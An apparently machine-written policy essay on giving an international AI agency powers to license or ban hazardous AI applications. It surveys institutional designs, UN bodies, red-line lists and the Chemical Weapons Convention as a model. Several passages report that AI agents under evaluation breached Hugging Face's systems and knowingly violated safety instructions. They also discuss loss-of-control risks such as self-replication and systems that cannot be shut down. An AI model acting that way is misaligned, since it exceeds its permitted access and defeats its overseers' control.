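# Extending an International Agency for AI to Control Hazardous Applications

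## The proposed agency and what an extension would add

The International Agency for AI is a proposed body for governing artificial intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, called for the immediate creation of this "global, neutral, non-profit" agency in an essay in *The Economist* in April 2023. Marcus repeated the central passage soon afterwards in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*. The agency would look for governance and technical solutions that promote "safe, secure, and peaceful" AI, with guidance and support from governments, large technology companies, non-profits, universities and society at large. Nobody had founded it by early December 2026.

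The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI* lists problems that concerned Marcus and Reuel, including misinformation, election interference, the development of new toxins, privacy, fairness and transparency. Their main complaint was that countries were acting with little coordination. Governments had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in the previous year, and Italy had even banned ChatGPT. They cited two precedents for an agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and has inspection rights, and, as a milder one, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which advises states.

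The proposal is much closer to the second of those precedents. Marcus and Reuel did not ask for the agency to have power to license AI products, ban a use, inspect a company or penalise a state. Marcus favoured some of those powers but kept them separate from the global agency. *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), his written answers to US senators that June, gives the global agency one task, "to coordinate international policy". It lists licensing, audits after release and a review of large-scale deployments modelled on the US drug regulator as separate items. Marcus did not say who should run them, but he also asked for a national agency able to act quickly on new risks, which suggests that he expected national governments to do most of the controlling.

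The idea won support early, partly because it required so little. Marcus recalls that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, surprised him by endorsing it in front of the Senate. Altman and colleagues have also proposed a much stronger international authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. A treaty drafter can therefore learn very little from someone's support for "an international agency" unless that person also specifies the agency's powers.

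A base agency provides only expertise, standards and advice. An extension would add the mandate and powers to control hazardous applications, which are uses of AI that the agency's rules list or define as dangerous enough to restrict or prohibit.

### Seven kinds of institution

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies on AI into seven models according to what each body would do.

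| Model | What the institution does | Commonly cited precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Assesses the state of the science without recommending policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Gives states a forum for agreeing on a response, and issues non-binding norms | G7, G20, OECD |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules, helps states apply them, sometimes certifies industries or jurisdictions | International Civil Aviation Organization, Financial Action Task Force |
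| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevents the production, spread or irresponsible deployment of something dangerous | IAEA, especially its safeguards department |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Warns of emergencies and coordinates the response | Financial Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pools money and researchers on a common problem | CERN |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Brings a technology to states or people without it | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |

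The review places Marcus and Reuel's agency in the second model. Institutions of this kind produce agreement by helping governments find compromises and putting some normative pressure on them, and they can publish informal standards while treaty negotiations drag on. This reliance on agreement has known weaknesses, since a broad membership tends to settle on the lowest common denominator and governments may ignore a non-binding agreement.

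An extension would move the agency into the fourth model, whose tools are bans and moratoria, non-proliferation rules, export-control lists, licensing, registers of key materials, and verification (gathering evidence on whether a state or company keeps its commitments). Each of these tools has requirements that a forum does not. A ban needs a definition precise enough to tell a breach from lawful conduct. Licensing has little effect unless the agency, or a national regulator acting under its rules, can refuse a licence. Verification requires access to places, records or machines, which their owners would often prefer not to give.

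The third model lies between the two and may be the more realistic outcome. One proposal of this kind, from Robert Trager and colleagues, is jurisdictional certification, in which an organisation would certify how well each jurisdiction regulates AI and leave the state to regulate companies. Members would put up trade barriers against uncertified jurisdictions. This would give an agency real influence without sending inspectors into companies' offices.

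Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, draw a similar line. They split rule-making into four functions: setting safety standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing hardware. For the goal of safe development and use, they answer "yes" to the first two and "maybe" to the other two. When they surveyed existing efforts in 2023, they found standard-setting bodies working on the first function and national export controls on chips serving the last, but no international effort to monitor compliance.

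The models describe functions, and one agency can perform several. The review lists the IAEA under coordination, enforcement and the distribution of benefits. A consensus-building body could therefore, in principle, acquire enforcement powers, although the review leaves open whether AI needs a hybrid agency with a dual mandate to promote the technology and restrain its dangerous uses.

Drexel and Depp, two of the critics in the review, think states would find the fourth model's intense oversight prohibitively hard to negotiate even if the technical side worked. Another critic, Howard, objects to the goal itself, arguing that central control over access to advanced AI would entrench today's leading companies and reward anyone willing to steal a model. This objection applies most strongly to control of AI models. An agency that restricted particular uses without restricting access to models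 would avoid much of it, but would find violations harder to detect.

### The parts of an agency and the price of joining

An intergovernmental agency begins with a founding treaty, which states its purposes, creates its organs and sets out its members' obligations. The treaty binds only the states that accept it. The agency usually has three organs. The assembly, where every member has a seat, typically meets once a year to set the budget and general direction. A smaller governing board meets more often and makes decisions that cannot wait for the assembly. The secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, drafts standards, collects reports and, if the agency has verification powers, carries out inspections.

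The balance among these organs matters more once the agency can impose restrictions. The IAEA gives continuing oversight of operations to its Board of Governors rather than its annual General Conference, and the legal scholar Simon Chesterman has recommended the same arrangement for an AI agency. In Gutierrez's proposal, which the review also describes, a forum of member states decides by supermajority and a secretariat can issue alerts about dangerous systems. His proposal also adds an arbitration board to hear complaints from member states and from developers who contest an alert. A purely advisory body needs such a board less because its advice restricts nobody.

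Marcus and Reuel's "non-profit" fits this structure awkwardly. A non-profit backed by companies and universities, among others, can convene experts and publish standards without a treaty, but it cannot place a legal duty on a state. If the base agency starts as a non-profit, the extension has to supply the treaty as well as the powers.

A base agency would require little of its member states beyond a contribution to the budget, some officials' time, and perhaps an annual report. Governments could ignore its advice. An extended agency would require much more, to an extent set by its founding treaty. Because treaties bind states but companies build and sell most AI, a member would normally have to pass laws applying the agency's rules to its own firms. If the assembly or board decides by majority, a member may have to apply a restriction it voted against. If the agency verifies compliance on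 site, foreign officials may see commercial or security secrets.

Drafters can reduce one of these drawbacks by accepting more of another. Under Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, domestic regulators do the inspections, which lowers the risk that industry secrets leak, but a state that fails certification loses trade. Rumman Chowdhury instead proposes a global body for generative AI that would make decisions binding on companies, up to halting the use of a model, and that the companies would pay for. The agency would deal with companies directly, but governments would have to surrender more control over their own industries than under most of the other designs.

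### Models, capabilities and applications

The discussion above assumes that the agency knows what it is controlling. It could control at least three things, which proposals often fail to distinguish. A model is the trained system, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. A capability is something the model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An application is someone's use of an AI system for a particular purpose.

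A model that is good at finding security flaws in software can be used for both defence and attack. A technician responsible for a hospital's records system could use it to find and repair a flaw, while an extortionist could use it to find the same flaw and write a program that breaks in. Most of their working steps may even be the same, because a careful technician will sometimes build a working attack to confirm that the flaw is real. They differ in whether they had permission and in what they did after finding the flaw. In 2023, Ho and colleagues had already listed scanning code for vulnerabilities among the capabilities that could threaten critical infrastructure.

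Keeping the model off the market, or forcing the developer to remove the capability, stops both the extortionist who would attack the hospital's software and the technician who would repair it, so the flaw remains. Only a rule about the application can permit the repair and forbid the attack. Applying that rule requires finding out who is using the model, on whose software and why, and none of that information is in the model itself. A company that runs the model on its own servers can see the requests and may be able to guess. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, only the user may be able to know.

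Controlling uses is therefore a different task from limiting training. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power in a small number of places, and an authority can state its limit as a quantity. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, wants an international agency to approve training runs above a certain size. Such a limit could start with a handful of governments, because it most needs the cooperation of only a few states. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, showing that the United States, China and the European Union have more than half of the world's most powerful data centres and that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. But extortionists and their victims can be in any of those 150 countries, so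 a rule on uses has gaps wherever a government does not apply it.

Training limits become less effective over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. A threshold that covers every dangerous model in one year will miss equally dangerous ones a few years later, unless the agency keeps lowering it and so brings more and more ordinary work under control. Training limits also restrict harmless uses along with harmful ones. Kaushik and Korda, critics quoted in the Institute for Law and AI's review, compare indiscriminate regulation of AI to "regulating the concept of nuclear fission itself". That is a good argument for regulating applications, but it does not show that an agency could find the harmful ones.

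AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, complicate the definition of an application. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents a UN expert panel's findings on the incident, including that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly violate safety instructions. An extension ought to cover this kind of break-in, but a treaty that defined a hazardous application only by the user's intent would have had trouble doing so, because OpenAI's purpose was to test its agents. Drafters could make the operator answerable for what an agent does as well as for what the operator intended.

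### What the United Nations already has

The experts who examined that breach belong to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of two UN bodies for AI governance. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of August 2025, established both bodies, and neither deals with military matters.

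The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They synthesise and analyse existing research, produce one summary report a year, and add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. The resolution requires the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments that a use of AI is dangerous but has no mandate to tell them to prohibit it. The resolution also gives the Panel no right to demand documents from a company or test a model.

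Within those limits, the Panel has been quick. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, which covers seven areas from the science of AI to human rights and security, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The brief on the Hugging Face breach followed on 21 September, within months of the incident. The United Nations states that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. That independence would be valuable to a control agency, which needs someone to identify new dangers without first seeking approval from the governments concerned.

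The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss cooperation and compare practices. The co-chairs write a summary. Camelli and de Mooij describe the format as non-negotiating, meaning that participants exchange views and do not draft binding treaties. They add that the UN allocated no new money from its regular budget, so the Dialogue depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

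Its first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. This attendance shows that the UN can convene almost every state, but the statements made at the session are less encouraging for an extension. *Dialogue as Governance* found that they offered very little on a forum that could keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security, and that governments disagreed over whether human rights should be the basis for the discussion. The only recurring theme with a prospect of real commitments was access to the technology. Drafters may be able to use that, since an agency with a dual mandate could offer access to states that accept restrictions.

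The next session is due in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that created the basis for both bodies. During that review, in the session that opens in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The review is the obvious opportunity to build an extension on the UN bodies. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders of more than a dozen countries signed, asks UN members to explore a new institution that could enable verification.

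A newer body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is outside this framework. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement to establish it with headquarters in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, which would give the organisation a firmer legal footing than either UN body has. Xinhua lists its aims as international cooperation and "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. These aims are close to those of the base agency, and Xinhua's report mentions no power to license, inspect or restrict anything.

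### The decisions, in order

Drafters of an extension would thus start from advisory and cooperative bodies, and would have to settle six matters. Each decision is listed below after the ones it depends on, though in practice negotiators would go back and forth. For example, a government may well refuse to agree on a list of banned uses until it knows who will inspect.

1. Which applications should the agency control? The answer fixes what members are promising, what a licence covers and what an inspector looks for. It includes whether to cover military uses, which the UN bodies exclude, and harmful acts by AI agents that no user requested.
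2. Where does its legal authority come from? The drafters could write a new treaty or attach powers to an existing body. They also have to decide whether one agency should both promote AI and restrain it, and how to update the mandate as the technology changes.
3. Who must belong, and how do members vote? Consensus protects each state from unwelcome restrictions and lets any one of them block a necessary one.
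4. What may the agency do about a hazardous application? It could license, restrict or prohibit uses itself, or certify national regulators who do so.
5. How will it check compliance, given that a permitted use and a prohibited one can involve the same model and nearly the same requests?
6. What happens after a violation, and who decides that one has occurred?

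## Deciding which applications to control

Some harmful uses of AI are better left to national regulators than to an international agency. If a bank's lending model wrongly turns down thousands of applicants, a national regulator can identify the bank, order it to correct the model and make it compensate the customers. Involving an international agency would add little and cause delay. Drafters therefore need a stricter test than whether an application is dangerous. Four criteria seem enough: how severe and reversible the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether national law can contain it, and whether an existing body already covers it.

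### The inclusion test

Severity depends on how many people a single use could kill, injure or leave without electricity, and equally on whether the harm can be reversed. A bank can repay customers who lose money, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. Penalties come too late to help the victims of irreversible harm, which is the main argument for controlling a use in advance.

A state has the strongest claim to influence another state's rules when the harm reaches its own territory, but international law recognises that claim only weakly. Chesterman (2021) explains in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that customary law, which grows out of states' accepted practice, obliges each state to prevent activities under its control from harming other states. In most cases, this duty requires due diligence. A government that took reasonable care is not responsible for a rogue actor on its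 territory and owes the affected states only a notification, which Chesterman doubts would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

National law can contain a harm if the country that suffers it can enforce its laws against whoever causes it. A country can withdraw a diagnostic tool from its own hospitals, but it can do very little about an extortionist abroad whose government is indifferent. National law also fails when the government itself is the offender, but an agency run by governments is poorly placed to help with that.

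Many existing bodies have an interest in AI, so drafters should ask which of them have the authority and means to act. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a treaty and inspectors, while the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. An AI agency could reasonably leave it to the OPCW to control the use of AI in designing chemical weapons, and cover biological weapons itself.

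The agency should control an application only if it meets all four criteria. This will exclude some serious wrongs, which is a real drawback. But each application added to the list gives some government a new reason not to join and requires the agency to have experts in another field.

### Can one agency handle such varied problems?

Ryan Nabil, who works on technology policy at a Washington think tank, argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that a single agency cannot handle all the problems AI raises. For example, he sees autonomous weapons as a problem of arms control, facial recognition as one of human rights, and poor countries' lack of access to AI as one of development. He thinks each needs its own kind of institution, and that the UN should work through the agencies it already has.

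He also rejects the comparison with nuclear energy. Despite their many disagreements, China, Russia and the United States tend to agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad for international security, but they have no comparable agreement on the long-term risks of AI. The ingredients of AI are also easier to obtain than fissile material, and private companies play a much larger role, so an agency designed to monitor governments and nuclear plants would be a poor fit for AI.

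A narrow list meets much of this objection, because Nabil criticizes an agency "without a specific mandate" and a list of four or five applications is a specific mandate. The inclusion test also excludes his examples. Lack of access is not a hazardous application, and most harm from facial recognition stays inside one country. Autonomous weapons are severe enough to qualify but already have their own forum. Nabil concedes that disagreement may be less of an obstacle in specific, well-defined areas.

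His concession is limited, however. A short list makes agreement possible but not likely. In 2023 the General Assembly voted on its first resolution on autonomous weapons, a non-binding text that did little more than stress the need to address them. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight more, including China and Israel, abstained. A short list also does not remove the problem of expertise, because someone who can judge a tool for designing viruses will usually know nothing about power grids. With only a handful of applications, though, an agency could at least hire a separate team for each.

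### Three existing lists

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asks governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the appeal, which they launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, and Marcus.

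The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but it gives examples under two headings. Those on uses concern what people may do with AI:

- delegating nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to it
- killing with weapons that lack meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deceiving people into thinking that they are talking to a human
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors
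- manipulating large populations with persuasion beyond the level of human experts

Those on behaviours, meaning what the systems themselves can do, cover the uncontrolled release of agents able to attack critical infrastructure, systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that people could not switch off immediately if they lost control of them.

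The distinction between uses and behaviours is useful because it determines whom a rule binds. A rule on uses binds the operator, while a rule on behaviours binds the developer, who must test the system before anyone has misused it. The campaign does not always keep the two separate. It lists releasing an attack agent as a behaviour, although a person does the releasing, and its rule on persuasion combines a capability with a use. A treaty would have to separate these, or it would be unclear whether a developer who only trained the system had violated the treaty.

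The list in the European Union's AI Act is the only one of the three that is law. Its eight original prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Seven ban harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or school, and using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion. The eighth restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It added two prohibitions, which AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, describes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. From 2 December 2026, nobody may market or use AI systems that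 generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The regulation repealed none of the earlier bans, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out, so the list now has ten entries.

The Act also has a longer list of high-risk uses, which it permits subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. The fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and AI built into products already covered by safety law has until 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the supporting technical standards were late. An agency that licensed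 applications would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, and should probably have its standards ready before it sets a date.

Chesterman's list is the shortest. He considers comprehensive global regulation of AI "unrealistic and probably undesirable", and would have an international agency control only activities that violate fundamental norms or seriously threaten other countries. His main red line is the weaponisation of AI, which narrowly means lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but more broadly includes systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. In 2021, he expected states to agree to little more for such systems than a principle of human control, with periodic reviews of whether research needed limits. The Hugging Face breach makes that part of his mandate look more urgent than it did then. It is still the hardest part to define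 because, unless the treaty accepts a test result as a substitute, nobody can observe that a system is uncontainable until it has escaped.

Chesterman would add a rule that nobody may deploy an AI system that investigators cannot trace to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer. This rule is attractive because it requires no judgement about which uses are dangerous, and it would help states enforce their laws against offenders. He thinks a register of all AI systems would be unworkable, and suggests instead that systems identify themselves or carry a digital signature that nobody may remove, although a criminal running an open-weight model would remove the signature anyway.

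No prohibition appears on all three lists. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and Chesterman both include autonomous weapons and loss of control, which the EU's list leaves out. The EU and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* both include social scoring and child sexual abuse material, which are not among Chesterman's red lines. Most of the EU's prohibitions protect people from their own employers, schools and police, and would fail the border criterion. They are reasonable for the EU, whose members share a court and a law of rights, but drafters could not turn the list into a world treaty without changing its substance.

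### List, purpose or tested capability

Once drafters have chosen an application they still have to define it, and they can do so in three ways.

A list names each controlled application. An entry might cover "a system that can open or close circuit breakers on a transmission network without an operator's approval". Companies can tell whether that applies to them, and an inspector can check it against a wiring diagram. But an entry covers only what its drafters thought of, and a company could avoid this one by having an operator approve every action without reading it.

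A ban defined by purpose covers any use of AI that aims at a stated result, such as causing disease in people, animals or crops. It applies even to methods that nobody has invented yet. Purpose is hard to prove, however, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist can send a model the same request. The ban also doesn't cover harm that no user intended, as in the Hugging Face breach.

Under a definition based on tested capability, control begins when a model can complete a set test, such as breaking into a simulated network of a given difficulty. Evaluators can measure this before any harm occurs. The large AI companies already work this way. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's promise to halt development of models above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the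 companies set their own thresholds, and the campaign notes that someone would have to harmonise them. Scores also depend on the tools and effort that testers use. A capability threshold would also restrict legitimate users, such as hospital technicians, as well as extortionists.

Each definition fails in a different place, which is a good reason to combine them. Drafters have an example in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

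### Schedules and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the Convention's lists and water companies use it by the tonne, but dropping a cylinder of it on a town is a chemical attack.

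The lists, which the Convention calls schedules, determine how closely the OPCW monitors a chemical, not whether it counts as a weapon. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can also be made into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Companies that handle more than set quantities of these chemicals must declare them, and inspectors can check the declarations.

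In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Novichoks were on no schedule, although a Soviet chemist had published structures for them in 2008. The poisoning still broke the Convention because of the general purpose criterion, but the agents were not routinely monitored. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of Novichoks to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia then made its own proposal. The member states adopted both by consensus on 27 November 2019, using a simplified procedure for technical changes. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020 and were the first changes to the schedules since 1997.

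An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. Its main text would prohibit using AI for certain purposes, whatever the method. Its schedules would list the applications that need a licence or a report, and could use test scores to set the threshold at which an entry applies. The prohibition would still apply if the schedules became outdated.

The analogy between chemicals and software fails in several ways. A chemical has a fixed structure, so a laboratory can establish whether a sample is on the list, but a developer can retrain a model slightly or connect it to new tools so that it no longer matches its entry. Ten tonnes of thiodiglycol in a small ink factory would make an inspector suspicious, but the number of copies of a model is useless as evidence, because anyone who has one can make more at almost no cost. For the same reason, an agency could never confirm that a state had destroyed its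 last copy, whereas the OPCW has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons.

Another problem is that treaties are slow to amend. The Novichok amendment took 27 months from the attack to its entry into force, which was quick for a treaty. By the estimates Ho and colleagues cited, a training limit could go badly out of date in that time. Schedule 1 also depends on there being chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. Very few AI capabilities are like that, so an AI treaty would have a short list of prohibitions and rely much more on licences.

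The Chemical Weapons Convention can still control some hazardous uses of AI directly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that the OPCW began a list of possible misuses of AI in chemical weapons in March 2026. The treaty's general purpose criterion already covers chemical weapons designed with a model's help, so an AI agency would have little reason to write its own rule for them.

### Civilian uses only, or military uses too

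The EU's AI Act excludes military matters, as do the UN's two AI bodies. Nabil recommends that the UN begin with non-military uses, where the major powers are less divided, and build up its competence and reputation before taking on harder ones. Chesterman would start with weapons. He argues that states have already given up chemical, biological and blinding weapons, and will accept limits on autonomous ones if their opponents do the same.

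Recent diplomacy supports Nabil's position. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. An expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted much more, and had jointly called for states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

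At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The UN's head of disarmament called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass might be half empty, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.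 The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

The talks have produced some ideas that an AI agency could borrow. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for two tiers of rules. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law, and restrict all others. This is close to a division between prohibited and licensed applications.

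Bruun and colleagues also show that definitions can be hard to agree on. In 2025 India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term "autonomous weapon" to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target, partly because a looser definition might include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, thought that selecting a target already included identifying it, and that adding "identify" would narrow the talks too much. A few states, including China, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which most others wanted to drop. Bruun and colleagues think these arguments were really about which weapons would escape the rules. Drafters of an AI treaty should expect similar arguments over the wording of its definitions.

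A purely civilian mandate, however, would let a defence ministry remove a laboratory that designs viruses from control by taking it over. The chemical and biological weapons treaties avoid this by binding armed forces as well. The most workable compromise is probably a civilian mandate that exempts military work unless those treaties already forbid it. Autonomous weapons would stay with the Geneva talks until at least 2028. If those talks fail, willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though probably without the largest military powers.

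### Sorting six applications

The table applies the test to six applications. "Uncontrolled" means that the agency does not control the application, though national law may still restrict it heavily. An application that passes the test is licensed if it has legitimate uses worth keeping and prohibited otherwise.

| Application | Severe or irreversible harm | Crosses borders | Beyond national law | No capable body | Result |
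|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis tool | Yes, for individual patients | Rarely | No | No | Uncontrolled |
| Service that finds software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Licensed above a tested capability |
| Live facial recognition | Yes, for people whom a state persecutes | Rarely | Only if the state is the offender | Partly | Uncontrolled |
| Control of a power grid | Yes | Where grids connect | For neighbouring states | Yes | Licensed where grids connect |
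| Design of biological agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prohibited for weapons, licensed for research |
| Nuclear launch decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prohibited |

The diagnosis tool is the easiest case. It can kill a patient, but medical device regulators know which hospitals use it and can order them to stop.

Leaving live facial recognition off the list is uncomfortable, because a government can use it to find and imprison its critics. But even the EU, which restricts its use by police, allows exceptions for finding abducted people, preventing an imminent attack and locating suspects in serious crimes. All 193 members of UNESCO have endorsed a recommendation against mass surveillance, but it is not binding. Given the disagreement over human rights at the Global Dialogue, adding this use would probably drive away members the agency needs for its other work. Exports of surveillance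 systems would be a better candidate for the list because, unlike a government's use of facial recognition at home, they cross borders.

A failure on one power grid can spread to another. In 2003 a fault on a line in Switzerland set off a blackout across almost all of Italy. Italy could not have regulated the Swiss operator, so a grid passes the test only if it is connected to one in another country. Prohibiting automation would make no sense, because operators have good reasons to use it. Grid operators are easy to find, and a national regulator could license them to the agency's standard.

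Researchers design altered viruses to make vaccines and deliver gene therapies, so a complete ban on designing biological agents would block this medical work. The Biological Weapons Convention bases its prohibition on purpose. An AI treaty could repeat that prohibition and require a licence for services whose models pass a specified test of biological design ability.

Handing a nuclear launch decision to AI has no benefit that could justify the risk, and the leaders of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control. But the use is entirely military, and no outsider could inspect the command systems, so a declaration by the nuclear-armed states is more realistic than a rule that the agency enforces. Its wording would matter a great deal, because AI can largely determine a decision that a human still makes, for example when an AI system warns a president that missiles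 will land in ten minutes. A ban on automatic launch would not cover that case, but the wording in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* might, because it extends to critical command-and-control decisions.

The hardest borderline case is the service that finds software flaws. Simple scanners have existed for decades and should stay uncontrolled, so a licence requirement needs a threshold. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests one in its examples: the discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". This threshold depends on the speed of defenders as well as the ability of the model, so an unchanged service could cross it if defenders became slower at patching.

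The conditions of the licence are even harder to decide. Letting customers scan only software whose owner has consented would suit the hospital technician, but it would stop an independent researcher from checking a free software library that thousands of companies run, since she cannot ask them all. Such checks are some of the most useful security work. A better condition would let anyone examine published code and require the owner's consent before the service accesses a live system. The extortionist could still use the service to find a flaw in the published code, and then attack the hospital with a program he writes elsewhere. A licence would be worth having because it would stop careless and unskilled attackers and delay competent ones, but governments should not promise that it would do more.

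### Would the list let governments police speech?

*An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, criticises Marcus and Reuel's proposal on this ground. They suggested that the agency could convene experts on misinformation, develop tools against it and consider how governments might penalise its wide-scale spread. The commentary accepts that governments would impose any penalties, but warns that a ruler who wanted to silence someone could cite the agency as a neutral authority on what is false.

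This is a good objection to that part of the base agency. It has less force against an extension that controls the applications in the table, because none of them concerns what people may say. However, the inclusion test alone does not keep speech off the list. Foreign interference in an election can be serious, crosses borders and is hard for national law to reach, so it passes the test more easily than facial recognition does. Mass manipulation was also one of six areas of concern raised at every workshop the red lines campaign held, so someone will propose adding it to the list.

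Drafters should therefore exclude it expressly. The treaty could say that the agency may not list an application because of the opinions or factual claims its output expresses. The agency could still restrict instructions for making a pathogen, because it would be restricting them as a means to a weapon. The exclusion belongs in the treaty's main text, because schedules are designed to be easy for members to change. Referring to existing human rights law instead would be weaker. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights limits the restrictions states may place on expression, but China has signed and not ratified it.

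The commentary's second argument is harder to answer. People use generative AI for countless purposes, and a government that wanted to control them would have to monitor its citizens' use and punish anyone who strayed from the approved purposes. A list of prohibited uses is much less intrusive than a list of approved ones, because everything it does not mention remains lawful. But a provider looking for the few customers who want to design a virus may have to screen everyone's requests, including political ones, and a government could then demand the records. The treaty can require providers to delete records that do not concern a listed application, but it cannot force a government that already spies on its citizens to comply.

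## Giving the agency legal authority

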